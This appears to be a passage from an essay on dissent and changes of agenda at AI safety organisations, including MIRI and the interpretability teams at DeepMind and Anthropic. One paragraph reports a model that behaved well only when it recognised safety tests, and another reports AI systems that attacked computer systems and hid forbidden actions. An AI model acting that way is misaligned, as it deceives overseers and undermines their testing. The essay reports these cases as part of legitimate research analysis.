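OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers a wider range of disagreements than the law. It applies to any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers or society, and its examples include gaps in alignment processes. Staff can take these concerns to their manager, the compliance team or an anonymous hotline. The policy forbids both obvious retaliation, such as reducing someone's responsibilities, and subtler retaliation, such as repeatedly isolating them.

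The compliance team then checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. It can refer the matter to senior leaders or a board safety committee, or conclude that the decision was properly made. According to the policy, if a decision was well-intentioned, soundly reasoned and properly debated, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That rule is sensible for a compliance office, which can't settle scientific disputes. But the team also consults subject experts, and in a small field those experts may include people who chose the agenda.

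In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, judged OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive among frontier companies. Few competitors had published theirs. In December 2025, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that Anthropic was about to become the second major AI company to do so. It also questioned how much of OpenAI's earlier policy was public relations, since the company had published it after the row over its confidentiality terms. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many people had raised concerns and what happened to them afterwards.

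Anthropic's published policy is narrower, covering suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI notes that the company handles other misconduct under policies it had not made public. Anthropic also describes an emergency channel for harmful uses of its services and a forum where staff can suggest safety improvements. A researcher who thinks the rules themselves are too weak would most naturally use the forum. When Anthropic dropped one of its commitments in February 2026, an employee who opposed the change could not report the company for breaching that commitment, because it was no longer in force.

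The table compares how California law and OpenAI's policy would probably treat several disagreements.

| The employee believes that | California law | OpenAI's policy |
|---|---|---|
| The company illegally hid a serious accident | Any employee can report it | Treats it as possible misconduct |
| A model could help someone make a biological weapon | Staff responsible for such risks can report a specific danger | Treats it as a safety concern |
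| The company describes its weak safety tests honestly | Protects a report only if the weakness creates a specific catastrophic danger | Treats it as a safety concern |
| The company should stop racing its rivals | Offers little protection unless she can identify a specific catastrophic danger | May treat it as a safety concern, but can call it a business decision |
| The main research method will fail, though harmlessly | Offers no specific protection | Leaves it to ordinary discussion |

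Someone with the last complaint has no regulator to call, and a hotline would be little help. At a frontier company, they may be able to join a rival that has chosen a different method. Ruth can't, so she has to settle the question with the director who chose her method.

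## Safety organizations built around one research agenda

Some AI safety organizations depend on skills that few other employers want. Hirschman's theory and the models that grew out of it predict that researchers at such places will seldom leave over a disagreement, because they would have to give up the work they trained for. The theory and models also predict that these researchers will argue if criticism is safe and keep quiet if it could get them fired. People who worked hard to get in are expected to be slow to admit that the agenda is failing, and the people who designed it are expected to be slowest, because they have committed the most to it.

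The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, is the real organization most like Ruth's institute. It kept much of its research secret but wrote openly about abandoning that research.

### MIRI's 2017 research program

From 2013 MIRI worked mainly on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner should think about a world that includes it. In 2017 it added a new line of research that involved more programming. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) traced this research to ideas that he, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein had developed. The most ambitious part was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains today's neural networks. Networks trained this way are hard to understand, and MIRI hoped to build AI on foundations that people could inspect from the start.

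MIRI's staff wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language that few AI researchers use. Soares guessed that most outsiders would see no practical use in the research. MIRI had once hired only people whose "research taste" matched its own extremely closely. By 2018 it had relaxed this requirement somewhat, but Soares still warned readers who weren't excited by its earlier theories that the new work probably wouldn't excite them either. An institute that hires this way may hear little dissent even if everyone feels free to speak.

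MIRI decided to keep most of its results to itself unless it had a specific reason to release them. It worried that some insights might help others build dangerous AI sooner, and its researchers reported that they thought more freely when they knew nobody outside would see the work. Soares expected substantial drawbacks: MIRI would find it harder to recruit, it would get less criticism from outside scientists, and donors would struggle to judge whether the work deserved their money. Secrecy probably also made it harder for staff to leave for other jobs, because a researcher can't show a new employer results she has promised to keep secret.

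"None of us expect this research to die soon," Soares wrote. Several of his colleagues helped write the post, so "us" may have included many people, but anyone with doubts was unlikely to express them in a post meant to attract engineers.

### The leaders' change of mind in 2020

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares, its executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the problem was too hard or whether the theory was wrong. Part of the trouble was that the research was slow, and they thought AGI might arrive before it could produce results.

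According to the theory, committed people defend a failing agenda. This should apply most strongly to people like these two men, who had helped invent the program and had recruited others to work on it, but the prediction was wrong about both of them. Ruth's director, in a similar position, blames engineering. Soares could have done the same, since he had listed poor implementation as a possible cause and still had some hope in the underlying theory, but he stopped anyway. Other staff may have lost hope earlier and said nothing, which would mean the leaders were still slow, but no public record settles that.

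Soares was also in a better position than Ruth to admit failure, because he could help choose what MIRI did next and she has no such say at her institute. Dissonance theory may therefore predict defense of an agenda better among senior specialists than among directors, who can change the agenda and keep their jobs.

In its post, MIRI described three outcomes for the staff who had worked on the program, without giving names or numbers. Some left for other work, as the institute moved away from research "they were particularly suited for". Some tried to rescue the program, and others began different experiments. This suggests that specialists can leave in a group without having disagreed with anyone, because their leaders have ended the work that kept them there. Soares shared the hope of those who tried to rescue the program but thought his own time was better spent elsewhere, so their persistence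 may not have been mere loyalty to an old commitment.

Financial pressure doesn't explain the change well. The funder Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $4.38 million that year, about two thirds of the donations it listed, and MIRI felt secure enough to skip its winter fundraiser. A donor could have pressed for the change in private, but nobody has reported this. MIRI changed even though it could have afforded to carry on, unlike Nigeria's railway, which used public money to avoid changing.

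Arguments among colleagues may have helped move MIRI away from its 2017 program. During the pandemic, many of its researchers lived and worked together in the countryside, and MIRI reported that they tested ideas faster and changed direction more often, with this move the most notable example. Staff could plausibly have voiced disagreement in that setting, but no source names anyone who turned against the program before its leaders did.

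MIRI also tolerated work that its leaders did not believe in. In 2020 Evan Hubinger, then on its staff and now at Anthropic, published a comparison of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, although MIRI's research leaders were pessimistic about most proposals they had seen. Other employers were far more interested in this subject than in Haskell programs that nobody outside MIRI could read, so Hubinger had a better exit option than colleagues on the secret program.

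### The turn to policy in 2024

In early 2024, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that research would probably rank below policy and public communication. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. Bourgon said the priorities had changed because MIRI's leaders had become even less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because, after ChatGPT's release, the public and policymakers had taken warnings about AI more seriously than the leaders expected.

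According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), Bourgon's promotion from chief operating officer to chief executive coincided with the new strategy. Soares and Yudkowsky had been losing hope in their own research since at least 2020, so the change of chief executive probably does not explain the new strategy.

MIRI had changed direction several times before. Its founders originally wanted to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI because they assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided that this was wrong, and around 2003 they turned to alignment. They later spent several years building communities before taking up agent foundations. Bourgon wrote that if an old belief or strategy turned out to be wrong, MIRI should "just ditch" it. That makes an institute flexible, but it is harder on specialists, who can't retrain as quickly as their employer can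 change strategy. A reader asked at the time whether people MIRI had hired for their technical knowledge and their optimism about alignment could switch to policy work.

The clearest case of voice at MIRI is a footnote to Bourgon's announcement, in which Lisa Thiergart recorded her "dissenting perspective" on the whole strategy. She agreed that publicity could help in the short term but thought MIRI's greater strength was research. She wanted it to hire more empirical researchers and do technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards. She also expected more from persuading decision makers at AI companies than from new laws in the next few years.

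Thiergart is unlikely to have asked her employer to publish her objection if she feared dismissal, so speaking up was probably safe for her. It may not have been as safe for everyone, and one footnote isn't enough to tell how many colleagues agreed with her. By June, a technical governance team at MIRI was commenting on draft documents about AI risk from NIST, the US standards agency. This work resembles what she had asked for, but there is no source linking it to her objection.

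Another footnote reports a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in the fall of 2023. Their median estimate was that AGI was nine years away, but one of them expected it in 52. People whose estimates differ this much can agree about the science and still disagree about an agenda. Someone who expects AGI in nine years will drop a method that needs 15 more, even if she is certain it would work, while a colleague who expects AGI in 52 years will want to continue. The decisive experiment that Ruth could propose to her director would not settle this kind of dispute.

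MIRI stayed with the new strategy. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for stopping the development of superhuman AI. In a public discussion during MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a reader asked why donors should choose it over other organizations. A MIRI employee there gave a personal view of its former Agent Foundations team and warned that Soares, Yudkowsky and Bourgon might not share that view. Staff could evidently still discuss the old agenda in public without speaking for their leaders.

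### The end of the Agent Foundations team

The agent foundations research outlasted the 2017 program, but in June 2024 MIRI announced that the team would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, no longer expected this kind of work to produce significant results in time. The leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or making it an independent group that raised its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella, before deciding it should leave.

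Abram Demski, one of its members, was blunter, writing that August in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He had been out of work for a little over a month and had not yet found funding. In the first half of the year, he had spent much of his research time engaging with the process that led to the decision, and later looking for jobs and grants. His involvement in that process doesn't prove that the team fought the closure.

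Hirschman's roles were reversed at MIRI, where the leaders doubted an agenda that the team wanted to pursue. Ruth, by contrast, doubts an agenda that her director supports. As at the EPA, a threat to leave would have had little effect, because the leaders could spare the team. Demski's search for work fits the prediction that specialists have poor exit options, though a little over a month is not long to look for a research job.

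One MIRI staff member wrote in a public discussion of the announcement that the leaders lacked enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep paying for it, but that the research's existence was good on balance. An outsider said in the same discussion that they had drafted an open letter asking MIRI to keep the team. They dropped the idea after talking to the team's members and concluding that the research would do better in an organization that believed in it. The planned protest is publicly known only because this person mentioned it.

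Some of the team did find such an organization. Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that Demski and Scott Garrabrant joined him, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni at Resolution, where they plan to continue in the spirit of the MIRI team. They kept their agenda by changing employers, an exit option that didn't seem to exist when MIRI let the team go.

The evidence doesn't show that the researchers who kept praising agent foundations after their jobs ended are defending a commitment. Their leaders' case against the work was mostly that it was too slow. A researcher could accept every result and still think there was time, or that slow work on the right problem is better than fast work on the wrong one. They no longer needed to praise the work to keep their jobs, though their training still gave them a reason to defend it. Of the tests for defense described earlier, private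 bets on a future result would help most, if anyone could name a result that would come soon enough.

### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. One obstacle is that a single neuron often responds to unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first one's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hoped each feature would stand for something a person could recognize.

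In April 2024, the main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team were to make sparse autoencoders work on larger models and to study the autoencoders' basic properties. The team was close to a single-agenda group, although it was part of one of the world's largest companies.

The team then tested whether the tool was useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues built detectors for harmful intent in users' requests and tested them on requests unlike the training examples. Detectors based on sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, simple formulas that read a concept directly from a network's activity. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders on several other tasks, including spotting poor-quality data. Two members of the DeepMind team co-authored the paper. In 2025 the team cut back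 its basic research on sparse autoencoders.

This is much like the test Ruth could design. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team had predicted that a detector built from understandable parts would cope better with unfamiliar cases, which proved largely false. Before that, the team had mostly measured how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct a network's activity without using too many features at once. They improved that score, but nobody knew what score would be good enough to be useful. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, criticized his own agenda in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, saying that he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024.

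By December 2025 the team had also given up its larger ambition of reverse-engineering whole networks, because it was disappointed with its own and others' progress and the newest models offered better problems to work on. Its favorite example came from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had seemed not to misbehave in any of its safety tests because it could tell that they were tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts and subtracted it, which made the model less likely to notice that it was being tested. The measured rate of misbehavior rose to about 8 percent. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction for the same purpose.

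Nanda's team admitted to "significant tactical errors", which people defending a commitment would be unlikely to do. But the team also lacked one of the main reasons to defend its method. By its own account, its members' skills carried over well to other safety problems, so they could abandon the method and still do research. New evidence explains this change better than dissent does, because the people who reported the bad results had worked on the method themselves, and no source says that junior staff forced them to change course.

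Critics of this pragmatic approach argue that scientists driven by curiosity make discoveries whose uses nobody could have predicted, and that a team that keeps asking for practical results will miss them. The team says it can't rule out that the ambitious work would succeed with more time and money.

### Anthropic's interpretability team

A year later Anthropic's team announced a similar change. Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main project had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts that people can interpret. Over the previous year, the team had shifted toward research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

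Lindsey gave several reasons. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who monitor only what a model writes could miss a problem. AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needed to find out why. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce, while tools that translate internal activity into text were already helping Anthropic monitor its models.

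Of Lindsey's reasons, only the difficulty of a complete account counts against the old agenda. The others are new, more urgent demands, which might have drawn the team away even if the old research had been going well. Google DeepMind's team, by contrast, could point to a failed prediction. Again, no source credits staff who disagreed with the old agenda with the change, and it isn't known whether anyone on the team opposed the new one.

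Nick Cammarata drew a different conclusion that fall. He wrote in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the prospects for understanding whole networks might be far better than he had feared. He thought that researchers, himself included, had misread the famous examples of tangled neurons. In one early vision network, much of the tangle came from flaws in the design. Ordinary improvements to that design, with the same training data, made 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. He called this a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers can study a network directly, without first untangling it with a sparse autoencoder. He therefore also has little use for that method, which DeepMind's team cut back.

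OpenAI and Goodfire, the startup where Cammarata works, discussed an acquisition or partnership in 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. An interpretability researcher who dislikes her company's new priorities may therefore be able to move to another company, as well-known AI researchers do, and pursue the old ones there. When the Agent Foundations team left MIRI, there was no comparable demand for its work.

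### Institutes and company teams compared

The table compares the predictions with the evidence. "Untested" means the situation did not arise, and "unknown" means it may have arisen but left no public evidence.

| Prediction | MIRI | Google DeepMind's team | Anthropic's team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists rarely leave over a disagreement while their agenda lasts | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
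| They struggle to find similar work when it ends | Fits for Demski, unknown for those who left in 2020 | Untested | Untested |
| The most committed people defend a failing agenda | Fails for Soares and Yudkowsky in 2020 | Fails for Nanda | Unknown |
| Staff voice disagreement when it is safe | Fits for Thiergart, unknown for others | Unknown | Unknown |
| Staff whom leaders can spare have little influence | Fits if the Agent Foundations team opposed its closure | Untested | Untested |
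| Transferable skills make a method easier to drop | Untested | Fits | Fits |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to MIRI. The company teams moved from one kind of interpretability research to another, and their members could still use most of what they knew. MIRI's leaders turned from research to persuading governments, which is a much larger change for a mathematician. A fairer comparison would be a company that closed its interpretability team and offered the members jobs in public relations.

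The "unknown" entries are concentrated where silent disagreement would be recorded. MIRI called its public research unrepresentative of its work as a whole, and its leaders wrote its strategy posts. The interpretability teams' announcements describe what the teams decided and would not usually mention someone who objected in a meeting and was overruled. People who leave also have more reason to write than those who stay, if only because they need funding, as Demski did. Suppose 12 researchers at an institute disagree with its agenda, and 4 leave while 8 stay. If two of those who leave and one of those who stay publish accounts, it will look to a reader as if most of the doubters left, though two thirds of them stayed.

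Selective hiring makes it even harder to detect when staff are keeping their disagreement to themselves. A lack of complaints at MIRI in 2018 could mean that it had hired people who agreed with its agenda, and there is no direct evidence for any other explanation.

A large employer can make it easier for researchers to abandon a method because it has other problems for them to work on, but it may also be less patient. Lindsey's team wants much of its research to be useful within 18 months, and Nanda's within about ten years. MIRI supported agent foundations for 11 years, although its leaders thought time was short and few outsiders saw any use for the work.
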